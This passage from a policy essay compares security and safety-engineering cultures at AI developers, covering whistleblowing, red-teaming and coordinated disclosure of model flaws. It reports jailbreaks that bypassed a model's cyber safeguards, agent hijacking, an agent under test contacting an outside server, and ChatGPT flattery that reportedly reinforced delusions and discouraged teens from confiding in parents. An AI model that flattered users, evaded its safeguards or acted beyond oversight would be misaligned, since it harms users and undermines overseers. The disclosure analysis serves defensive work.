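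A looser rule has drawbacks too. If many people describe violence to a chatbot and very few commit it, most referrals will send the police to someone harmless, and some users will stop confiding in the chatbot. Whether OpenAI's balance is sensible depends on how many people it refers and how many of them turn out to be dangerous. OpenAI reports the number of data requests it receives from governments, including 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, but not the referrals it makes itself.

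The second account also shows the limits of a ban. Closing an account protects the service, but the person is still free and the developer can no longer see what they are planning. Security teams sometimes watch an intruder quietly to learn more. If a trust and safety team left a potential killer's account open for the same reason, it would find that decision very hard to defend afterwards.

### Researchers who look like attackers

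Security practitioners are also users, and their ordinary work resembles an attack. A penetration tester who asks a model for a program that exploits a flaw in a client's server may use the same words as a thief. Refusing such requests delays the tester and may leave the flaw open longer, but granting them gives the thief the program too.

A researcher's record doesn't always show that their work is legitimate. Anthropic describes an attacker who took data from thousands of organisations through a software supplier. The same person claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that they had broken into and extorted. A developer can check security testers' identities and loosen restrictions for those it approves, but freelancers without a well-known employer will probably find it harder to qualify.

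Security professionals object to losing access to AI capabilities. Newswav's *Cyber security experts warn White House of ‘dangerous’ Anthropic ban* describes an open letter in which they opposed taking "the best capabilities away from defenders". They were protesting a government ban, not a developer's usage policy, but when a model refuses a defender's request, it withholds the same help on a smaller scale.

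### Harm without a rule-breaker

Some users come to harm without breaking any rule. A lonely person might talk to a chatbot for hours every night and gradually come to believe that they have made a great discovery, because the chatbot keeps agreeing. Developers train models partly on which replies people prefer, and people often prefer agreement, so this can happen without an attack or a malfunction in the usual sense. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering.

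Detecting and banning offenders doesn't help when a user is in distress, because the account that reviewers would close belongs to the person they want to protect. The remedies are mostly changes to the product. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT to notice warning signs that build up over a long conversation and to direct people in distress to local help. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may receive an alert about acute distress, but they can't read the conversations. Trust and safety staff can propose such measures, but the people who train the model and design the product have to carry them out. Safety engineers could contribute more than they seem to now, since they already study accidents in which every part works as intended.

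In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general demanded better safeguards and testing from AI companies, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. A letter published by the Iowa Attorney General argues that flattering and delusional replies have harmed people "without prior vulnerabilities" as well as children, the elderly and people with mental illness. If so, developers can't prevent this harm just by identifying vulnerable users.

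Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) summarises the complaints. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They say ChatGPT has reinforced delusions, given dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged users to harm themselves or others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT has discouraged teenagers from sharing what they told it with their parents or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

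OpenAI replies that it has introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. But Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said in October that some of that version's protections didn't work as intended.

The courts have yet to test these claims, and causation will be difficult to prove. ChatGPT has so many users that some will already have been close to suicide when they talked to it, so a list of deaths doesn't show that ChatGPT raised the risk. A conversation in which it coached someone towards suicide would be much stronger evidence about that case.

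The states want penalties, damages and court orders to change how ChatGPT works. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. The sums could be large. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved claims from nearly every state.

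The states are suing under consumer protection laws and accuse OpenAI of misleading people about how well it tests ChatGPT. A company's public descriptions of its safeguards can therefore become evidence against it. Lawyers might respond by advising developers to publish less, as many did with reports on computer breaches. But the states also accuse OpenAI of failing to disclose known risks, so publishing less could carry just as much legal risk.

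### How the staff see their work

Many people in trust and safety doubt that their employers will back them. Practitioners in workshops for *Content Moderation Futures* blamed poor moderation on underinvestment in user safety, bad working conditions and the pressure to operate worldwide. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) found that AI ethics staff, whose duties often overlap with those of trust and safety, relied heavily on "aggressive personal initiative and emotional labor" to get anything done.

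Their jobs aren't secure either. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026) notes that several companies dissolved or sharply cut their ethics and trust and safety teams in the layoffs of 2022 and 2023. It also describes a post with much firmer standing, the clinical safety officer. NHS England requires both the makers of health software and the organisations that use it to appoint one. The officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and is accountable for the system's safety documents. Trust and safety has a professional association but no comparable licence, so its practitioners have less formal backing when they object to a launch.

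Reviewers also have to look at what they remove. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. In a 2024 study, Ruth Spence and colleagues surveyed moderators and found more psychological distress among those who saw disturbing material more often. Supportive colleagues seemed to soften the effect. A survey taken at one moment can't prove that the material caused the distress, but the pattern is consistent with that.

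Classifiers can reduce how much of this material reviewers see, but people have to label the training examples. In January 2023, Time reported that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI, through a contractor that paid them less than $2 an hour. The four workers Time interviewed said the work had mentally scarred them. OpenAI's 2026 account of its review process explains how the company protects users' privacy from reviewers, but it doesn't cover protections for reviewers exposed to disturbing material.

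## Where do the two ways of working collide inside an AI developer?

The habits of safety engineering and security practice conflict inside an AI developer when someone has to decide who may read a document, who may hear a complaint, whether a test result matters or whether a job should keep running. Several people have left OpenAI and described what happened there, so much of the public evidence comes from that company and can't show whether other developers do better.

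### Who may see a project

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tightened its internal secrecy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft by Chinese AI rivals* (2025) describes stricter controls on sensitive information and closer vetting of staff. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched*, describes a policy called "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and new products. OpenAI had used it while developing o1, its first reasoning model. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that the policy also restricts who may discuss a project in shared spaces. The company also put fingerprint scanners on its offices and kept some technology on computers that never connect to the internet.

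Design & Reuse quotes a person close to OpenAI's security team as saying that an episode with DeepSeek had made the company "much more rigorous". DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had released a competing model that January, and OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another's answers. But OpenAI also said it wasn't responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. Both statements can be true, because distillation needs only the answers that any customer can get. Tenting therefore does little to stop distillation, though it makes it harder for an employee or an intruder to steal the methods behind a model.

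Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story carried by The Star. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The hacker would probably have learned less if employees had discussed each project only with that project's team.

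Safety engineers want people outside a project to examine it, because its members share the same assumptions and usually the same deadline. An alignment researcher who has seen a training method go wrong elsewhere can't warn a team whose method is secret.

To estimate roughly what each side stands to lose, suppose each person with access has a 2% chance of noticing a particular hazard and a 0.1% chance of leaking the project's secrets, independently of everyone else.

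| People with access | Chance that someone notices the hazard | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45% | 3% |
| 100 | 87% | 10% |
| 600 | More than 99% | 45% |

Once 100 people can see the project, opening it to the whole company adds little to the chance that someone spots the hazard, while the risk of a leak keeps climbing. Suppose the developer instead starts with 30 people and adds ten specialists who each have a 20% chance of spotting the hazard. The chance that someone notices it rises to 94%, and the chance of a leak rises only to 4%. On these assumptions, a developer can keep a project fairly secret and still have it reviewed well. Deciding who picks the specialists is harder, because the project's managers may prefer reviewers who won't delay it.

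### A leak or a warning?

Woo and Palazzolo reported for The Information that OpenAI fired two researchers in spring 2024 for allegedly leaking information. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, worked on the superalignment team, which looked for ways to control models more capable than people.

Aschenbrenner told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had written an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign governments from stealing model weights or important algorithms. After what he calls a major security incident, he sent the memo to a couple of board members, and HR gave him a formal warning. When OpenAI later fired him for an alleged leak, he says, it told him that the earlier warning was why it was firing him instead of warning him again. By his account, the alleged leak was a document on preparing for highly capable AI, which he had shared with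 three outside researchers for feedback after removing a reference to a future computing cluster. When asked what was confidential in the rest, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for such AI by 2027 or 2028.

OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner's concerns about security led to his dismissal. Its spokesperson also disputed his description of the company's security and of the incident (the Honolulu Star-Advertiser carries this fuller reply). OpenAI said it had dealt with the incident and reported it to the board before he joined. The dates are hard to reconcile. The New York Times linked his remarks to the breach of early 2023, but Aschenbrenner places the incident a few weeks after a memo he wrote as an employee. He may have meant a different incident, or one of the accounts may be wrong. Outsiders can't settle it without the warning letter and the record of the dismissal.

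There is a reasonable case for OpenAI's rule against leaks, because a company can't let every employee decide which documents are harmless. Aschenbrenner's redaction shows that this one had contained something sensitive. He says a member of human resources called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. That seems a poor answer to a memo about theft, but the company did have to consider that it can't legally refuse to employ people because of their nationality.

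The case against punishing Aschenbrenner for sharing safety ideas with outside researchers depends on whether his colleagues did the same. He says they did so all the time. If so, a company with a just culture would ask why it had tolerated the practice before punishing one person for it. The warning he received for telling board members about weak security is harder to defend, because the board oversees the company and telling it is closer to reporting a hazard than to leaking. Employees who hear that a colleague got into trouble for this will probably keep quiet about such problems.

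Aschenbrenner was an alignment researcher asking for more secrecy, so this was hardly a case of a safety team seeking openness against a security team. He reported a weakness to those above him, as a safety engineer would, and it concerned a threat that security practitioners take seriously. He lost his job over a rule meant to protect secrets.

### The price of speaking

OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign agreements that restricted what they could say about it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher, risked nearly $2 million of vested equity (a stake in the company that he had already earned) by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never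 taken back anyone's equity, that the clause should not have existed and that he had not known about it (Fortune, 2024). Aschenbrenner, who left just before his equity vested, says he turned down close to $1 million rather than sign.

Security can't justify a clause like this, because a confidentiality agreement already protects secrets, and a promise not to disparage also covers opinions that contain none. Companies do have an ordinary reason to pay departing employees not to criticize them. Severance, unlike vested equity, is extra money, and Aschenbrenner allows that attaching such terms to it might be different.

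In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Ordinary whistleblower laws, they noted, mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI developers to agree to four things:

- Drop agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and never use vested equity to punish it.
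- Set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.
- Let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Refrain from retaliating against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A security practitioner could accept the first three requests fairly easily. The fourth lets an employee who may be angry or mistaken decide that the other channels have failed, and attackers will read whatever the employee publishes. The signatories conceded that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Their second request best answers the objection, because an employee who can speak privately to a competent outsider, as pilots could once NASA took over handling their reports, has less reason to go to a newspaper.

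### What the law now protects

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is the main new protection since the letter. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Any employee of a covered company may now report a breach of the law, such as a misleading public statement about catastrophic risk. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a serious danger that breaks no law.

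LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a danger qualifies only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also result from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief the board on the reports every quarter.

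If these rules had applied to Aschenbrenner's memo, he might have qualified, since LawAI thinks a broad reading could cover most people who work on information security. But theft of a model's weights is not one of the three ways, so he would have had to argue that the theft would lead to one of them. It would have been easier to show that OpenAI wasn't following security commitments in its published safety framework, a failure that any employee may report.

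The law leaves out contractors, whom developers often hire for red-teaming. An expert panel convened by the governor had recommended protecting them along with all employees and third parties, and San Francisco Public Press attributes the law's narrower coverage to late bargaining with industry. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. A lawsuit is a larger threat, because the employee can win damages and need only show that the report contributed to the punishment. The employer must then prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

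That rule matters because motives are hard to establish. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about children. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern of silencing, but the public facts don't establish that.

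Legal protection for whistleblowers also depends on someone being able to act on their reports. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* cites a survey of staff at leading AI developers in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports whistleblowers, ran the survey, so the most worried staff may have been more likely to respond. The European Union's AI Office has opened its own reporting channel, which Americans might use.

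Congress has considered a broader rule. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect anyone at an AI company who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security, with no 50-casualty threshold. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups were still listing whistleblower protection among measures that deserve Congress's attention.

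### Whose finding counts

Red-teamers may report a problem through the proper channel and still find that nobody wants the report. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who tested generative AI or worked closely with those who did. Eight were red-teamers, or engineers who also did red-teaming, at companies or research institutes. Five were university researchers, and the others were two outsourced testers, a product manager and an outside expert. The researchers coded the transcripts, starting from what people said rather than from a fixed theory, and grouped the codes into themes.

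Most interviewees described testing that began after the product was built, when a serious flaw would be expensive to fix. One outsourced tester said that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the testers should let the defending team win, to avoid "trouble later on". Another tested weather software and found a way to pause the sensors that fed it. His team also made the system produce false disaster reports, which managers first thought might be good publicity. When the managers realized how serious the flaw was, they grew furious and ordered the team to stop.

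The testers often had little standing. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team was four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues describe no team with formal power to block a release, and they found that red-teamers in industry seldom decide alone even what to test. The closest thing to a veto was Apple's App Store requirements, which a virtual try-on app for clothes and make-up fell short of when it failed tests under heavy load. The tester said this put everyone under a lot of pressure, and that colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides.

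The defenders in these stories would probably describe them differently. The weather team had disabled some monitoring before its attack, so an engineer could fairly ask whether a real intruder would have got as far. Someone also has to weigh each finding against the delay it would cause, and a tester who isn't held responsible for delays may ask for too much. These are good reasons to argue about how serious a finding is, but they don't justify telling testers to lose, because the manager then learns nothing about the product.

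The study can't show how common such treatment is. The interviewees were recruited through social networks and personal referrals, more than half had less than a year's experience, and the study does not include their managers' accounts. It also doesn't establish what happens at the large American developers.

### Who may stop work

A company can say that safety comes first without having decided who may switch something off. At least three kinds of people at an AI developer can stop something, each with different powers. Companies vary, but these powers are typically divided as follows.

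| | Security engineer on call | Release committee | Research lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can stop | An account, a machine or a network connection | A launch | An experiment or a training run |
| Speed | Minutes, at any hour | The next meeting | Hours, if the lead is reachable |
| Acts on | A suspicious signal | Test results and a written case | Scientific judgement |
| Usually can't | Decide whether a model is fit to release | Supervise work already running | Restore access that security has cut |

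Suppose that at two o'clock on a Saturday morning, an agent under test begins contacting a server outside the company. The on-call engineer, whose turn it is to handle emergencies, cuts the connection. (OpenAI's on-call staff faced a real decision about an agent under test in June 2026.) On Monday the research lead wants to restart the experiment, which was on day 12 of 14. The release committee meets on Thursday, but it reviews only launches. The connection is no longer a risk, but nobody has clearly been given the job of deciding whether the experiment is safe to restart.

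Security teams' habit of quietly watching an intruder also conflicts with safety engineers' preference for stopping a hazardous process at the first sign of trouble. When the suspicious actor is the company's own AI agent, watching it means letting a hazardous process continue.

A simple rule shows why reasonable people differ. If p is the probability that the alarm is genuine, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile when

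p × H > C.

If a stop costs $200,000 and one alarm in 50 is genuine, stopping for every alarm is justified only if a real intrusion would cause more than $10 million in harm. The engineer on call thinks mostly about that harm, since a missed intrusion would be the engineer's failure. The research lead bears the cost of the stop, because the lead's experiment has to start again.

Many chemical plants and oil companies give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe, because the person nearest the work often sees the danger first. The same rule would help at an AI developer, where a junior researcher may be the only one reading an agent's output. But a security practitioner would point out that an intruder with one stolen account could then shut down the company's research. Letting anyone pause a job for an hour but requiring a named person to extend the pause would keep most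 of the benefit and limit the damage.

OpenAI has given some of these powers to its Safety and Security Committee, which it created in 2024 with Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, among the members. That September, it gave the committee authority to delay a release. Delaying a release isn't always enough, since a model can do harm during internal use. In August 2026, OpenAI halted some "internal activities" with a new model over the cyber threat it might pose, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

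### Culture or money?

All four conflicts might have a simpler cause than culture, namely a company protecting its revenue. Safety and security staff might get along well enough if nobody were in a hurry to sell a product.

Aschenbrenner's account supports the view that OpenAI put commercial priorities ahead of both safety and security, rather than favoring security over safety. He says that managers called security their top priority but did not put it first when it required serious resources. OpenAI had also promised 20% of its computing power to the superalignment team's work, and he says it did not keep the promise because something else was always more urgent. As a dismissed employee, he has reasons to describe the company harshly. But the exit agreements also fit a commercial explanation better, since they protected the company's reputation. So does the 2025 clampdown, which sped up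 after a competitor appeared.

Some of the Chinese interviews fit it too. An engineer said their e-commerce company put shareholders first and aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, so that regulators would go after someone else.

But commercial pressure doesn't explain everything. The red team outnumbered by senior engineers was on a government project. On another, an outside expert tested a government chatbot against an official list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, a narrow task that can be explained without a profit motive. Ren and colleagues conclude that time and profit matter, but that managers also resist red teams because the teams' findings challenge earlier decisions and the people who made them. NASA, which had no product to sell, launched the shuttle *Challenger* despite engineers' warnings. Edgar Schein would add that attention to money is part of executive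 culture, so the commercial and cultural explanations overlap.

An experiment could help separate the effects of training and habit from those of business pressure. Researchers could describe the same failure to safety engineers and security practitioners at several developers and ask whether they would circulate a full account. Within each group, a random half would be told that a launch was two days away, and the rest that it was two months away. If 60% of security practitioners and 20% of safety engineers would withhold the account regardless of the date, training and habit explain the difference. If 20% of each group would withhold it with two months left and 60% with two days left, business pressure is the cause. People may answer a questionnaire more bravely than they act, so the researchers would also need records of real warnings and requests to stop work, showing who made them, how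 close the launch was and who overruled them.

Until someone collects such evidence, the most plausible reading is that companies often choose between the two professional habits on the basis of money. Keeping a failure secret costs a developer little and may protect its reputation, so managers have reason to accept a security argument for silence even when attackers would learn nothing useful from disclosure. They have less reason to accept one for slowing down research. A company that restricts what its staff may say but puts off expensive protections for its model weights is probably not following security culture at all.

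## When does publishing a flaw in an AI model help defenders more than attackers?

Publishing a flaw helps defenders more than attackers when defenders can act on the news and attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway. Software bugs often meet both conditions once the maker has a patch. Weaknesses in AI models meet them less often, because developers usually can't remove a weakness completely and rival models may share it. When they don't, telling all affected developers privately is usually better than publishing or keeping quiet, but researchers often have no good way to do so.

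### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers argued for years about what to do with a newly found bug. Supporters of full disclosure published it at once, so that users could protect themselves and the maker couldn't ignore it. Many makers preferred to keep bugs secret. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise that gives the maker time to fix the bug but sets a deadline.

Anthropic, which uses its models to find bugs in other people's software, gives a typical procedure in Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). From January 2027 it will work like this:

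1. Anthropic reports the bug privately to the people who maintain the software, with a patch or a workaround where possible.
2. If they don't answer within 15 days, Anthropic tries to bring in an outside coordinator. The best known, the CERT Coordination Center, dates from 1988.
3. Anthropic discloses a serious bug after 30 days and any other bug after 45. If attackers are already using the bug, the deadline is seven days.
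4. Once a patch is available, Anthropic waits another 30 days before it publishes the full technical details, so that users can install the patch.

Anthropic shortened the main deadline from 90 days because, when one model turns up a bug, the odds are growing that someone else's model will turn it up too. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes such a case from 2026. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and another firm, Wiz, found it independently. PHP's maintainers led the repair while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections before the announcement. OpenAI has since used this case as the basis for a five-stage plan in which maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response* (2026).

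Google's bug-hunting team, Project Zero, is going further by shortening the time between reporting a bug and publishing it. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announces a wait of 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team has also dropped the extra month it used to allow for installing patches, because attackers with AI can work out a bug from its patch almost immediately. It is shortening the deadline gradually because software makers warned that a sudden cut would expose users to unpatched bugs. They also feared that staff would fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones, or stop trying to meet deadlines they were sure to miss.

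### When publication pays

The decision comes down to an inequality. Publish when

harm averted because defenders act sooner > harm added because attackers learn.

Suppose 10,000 companies use a product with a flaw, and once attackers learn of the flaw, they break into 2% of the companies that are still vulnerable. The table compares a software bug, for which a patch exists, with a weakness that lets attackers hijack AI agents built on five developers' models. The developers can add filters against the hijacking, but these protect only a fifth of the companies. All the numbers are invented.

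| | Software bug with a patch | Model weakness without one |
|---|---|---|
| Companies still vulnerable if the finder keeps quiet | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Companies still vulnerable after publication | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that attackers find the flaw anyway | 50% | 20% |
| Break-ins averted because defenders act | 50 | 8 |
| Break-ins added because attackers learn | 10 | 128 |
| Expected break-ins: silence | 60 | 40 |
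| Expected break-ins: publication | 20 | 160 |

For the software bug, publication gets 5,000 more companies to install the patch. That helps only if attackers would have found the bug anyway, so it averts 5,000 × 50% × 2% = 50 break-ins. Publication also informs attackers who would otherwise not have known, which adds 1,000 × 50% × 2% = 10 break-ins. For the model weakness, the same arithmetic gives 8 averted and 128 added.

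If s is the share of companies still vulnerable under silence, p the share still vulnerable after publication and q the chance that attackers find the flaw anyway, the inequality simplifies to

p < q × s.

On these figures, publishing is right for the software bug if q is above about 17%, but for the model weakness only if q is above 80%. The formula also shows why researchers usually wait for a patch. Without one, users can do little with the information, so p stays close to s and publication mostly helps attackers. If the patch reveals the bug, as Silvanovich expects, q is close to 100%. Staying silent then leads to 120 break-ins, compared with 20 if the bug is published.

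Whoever finds the weakness could also tell only the five developers. If they add the same filters, the expected number of break-ins is 8,000 × 20% × 2% = 32, which is lower than under silence or publication. But this assumes all five read the report and act on it. The calculation also leaves out some benefits of publication, such as letting customers choose a safer product.

### Why AI may differ from software

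*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, which the legal scholar Peter Swire announced on the Full Disclosure mailing list (*New paper on Security and Obscurity*, 2004), tried to explain why experts disagreed so sharply about disclosure. Computer security specialists said that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers said that loose lips sink ships. The model rates each condition that makes secrecy useful as high or low. One condition is how much an attacker learns from each attack (Shostack + Friends Blog, *Swire on Disclosure*, 2004). An army benefits from hiding its landmines because outsiders can teach it little about them. Flaws in widely used software are hard to hide, and news of them prompts programmers to improve the code.

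Dave Aitel, of the security company Immunity, told Swire on the list that the comparison with physical security was wrong and that the paper might harm the law. He argued that people know when someone has stolen their chair, but not whether someone has broken into their computer. His argument is a good reason to distrust confident estimates of either side of the inequality, though it doesn't show which side is larger.

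Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that AI researchers borrowed the case for openness from computer security without checking whether it applies to AI. Software makers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which can't be patched. For example, criminals once imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no patch can stop people from trusting a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

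They were writing mainly about published research and models, such as GPT-2, whose larger versions OpenAI at first held back in 2019. But their question of whether defenders can do anything useful with the news applies equally to a flaw in a model. It also explains a quarrel from 2003, when a computer security researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could derive its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but the researcher had followed the custom of computer security, where flaws are easy to fix.

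Shevlane and Dafoe add that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. A researcher can therefore reduce harm by describing a weakness in general terms and withholding the working prompts.

Later evidence weakens some of their argument. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of harmful request. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Attackers could presumably do the same, so secrecy may protect less than hoped. Swire's condition also suggests this, since anyone can try thousands of prompts on a public chatbot and learn from each reply. Barton-Cooper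 and Gleave also say that some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, but Google maintains that fixing such problems takes long-term work. If Google is right, publication remains risky even when attackers are likely to find the weakness themselves.

### What counts as a fix

No fix for a model weakness is complete. Retraining only makes the behaviour rarer, filters also block innocent users, and monitoring may catch offenders too late. If a model's weights are public, people who already have a copy can keep using it without any of these fixes.

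The best-documented repair concerns Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers bypassed them and had the model identify software bugs and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, and Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

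Anthropic also found that several weaker models could identify the same bugs, so the jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have. Anthropic and other companies are drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks that includes this comparison. A jailbreak that made a model find the Log4j flaw would have rated as severe in December 2021, if no other tool could find it, but would rate zero today because every scanner detects that flaw. Raters may raise the score if a developer can't fix the weakness soon.

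Even in ordinary software, deciding whether a bug is fixed can take several rounds of messages with the maker. Project Zero will still track repairs, but its deadlines will no longer depend on them. A developer reporting on a model could similarly state how often an attack worked before and after a change, and how many harmless requests the change blocks, without calling the weakness "fixed".

### Reporting a flaw without getting sued

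Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a reporting system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a paper with 34 authors. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) explains its three parts:

- A standard report, with the details that a developer needs to reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is.
- A safe harbour, which would protect researchers who follow good-faith rules from lawsuits and from losing their accounts.
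- A coordination centre, which would pass on reports of flaws that affect several developers and track what each developer did.

A working version of the standard report appeared in July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes FLARE-AI, a website with six required questions and an optional longer form of up to 30 fields. The site is designed to send one report to every affected developer. Without it, a researcher warning a dozen organisations might spend a day or more filling in forms. At its launch, however, the site was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

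Legal protection is patchier. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law, but the policy doesn't clearly cover all research on AI. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, introduced a voluntary safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers for authorised work and to support them if someone else does (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*), but these promises don't bind prosecutors.

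Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour in any of ten American state bills on advanced AI, four of which had become law. None makes researchers liable for anything, but Disclose.io worries that developers with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers, though it labels this an inference. It prefers Connecticut's law, which defines a cyberattack as unauthorised access and so excludes authorised tests.

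### What developers offer

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with specific channels for reporting jailbreaks by August 2026. The main programmes differed a good deal.

| Programme | Accepts | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ways round account bans; not jailbreaks | A hijack must work at least half the time |
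| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks that defeat its biological safeguards | Application and non-disclosure agreement; reward of $50,000 |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Acceptance and a non-disclosure agreement that covers even repaired flaws |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 for cyberattacks | Open to anyone, unpaid; researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing, and may tell other developers |
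| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI | Conventional security flaws, where a programme exists; not jailbreaks | Vary |

OpenAI (2026) requires that a hijack work at least half the time, for the practical reason that staff can't easily investigate something they can't reproduce. But the rule excludes an attack that works once in 200 attempts, which would be enough for a patient attacker. Rewards have grown, and in July OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biological jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000.

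Researchers who aren't accepted into a private programme have few options. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply. Researchers who are accepted may have to agree to keep quiet indefinitely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly permit telling other developers whose models have the same weakness. Such an agreement could prevent the best choice in the worked example, which was to tell all five developers privately.

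Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's more open programme for cyber jailbreaks to government pressure after the Fable 5 episode. A better reason to treat biology differently is that people can patch software after a bug leaks but can't recall instructions for a weapon. That justifies keeping the prompts and the model's answers secret, but not hiding the existence of a weakness after the developer has dealt with it, or keeping it from rivals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to make roughly this distinction, with an independent clearinghouse to grade reports and coordinate repairs. The change would benefit them, since they find and report jailbreaks themselves, but it would also benefit developers who now learn of a weakness only when someone posts it online.

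### The strongest models for vetted users

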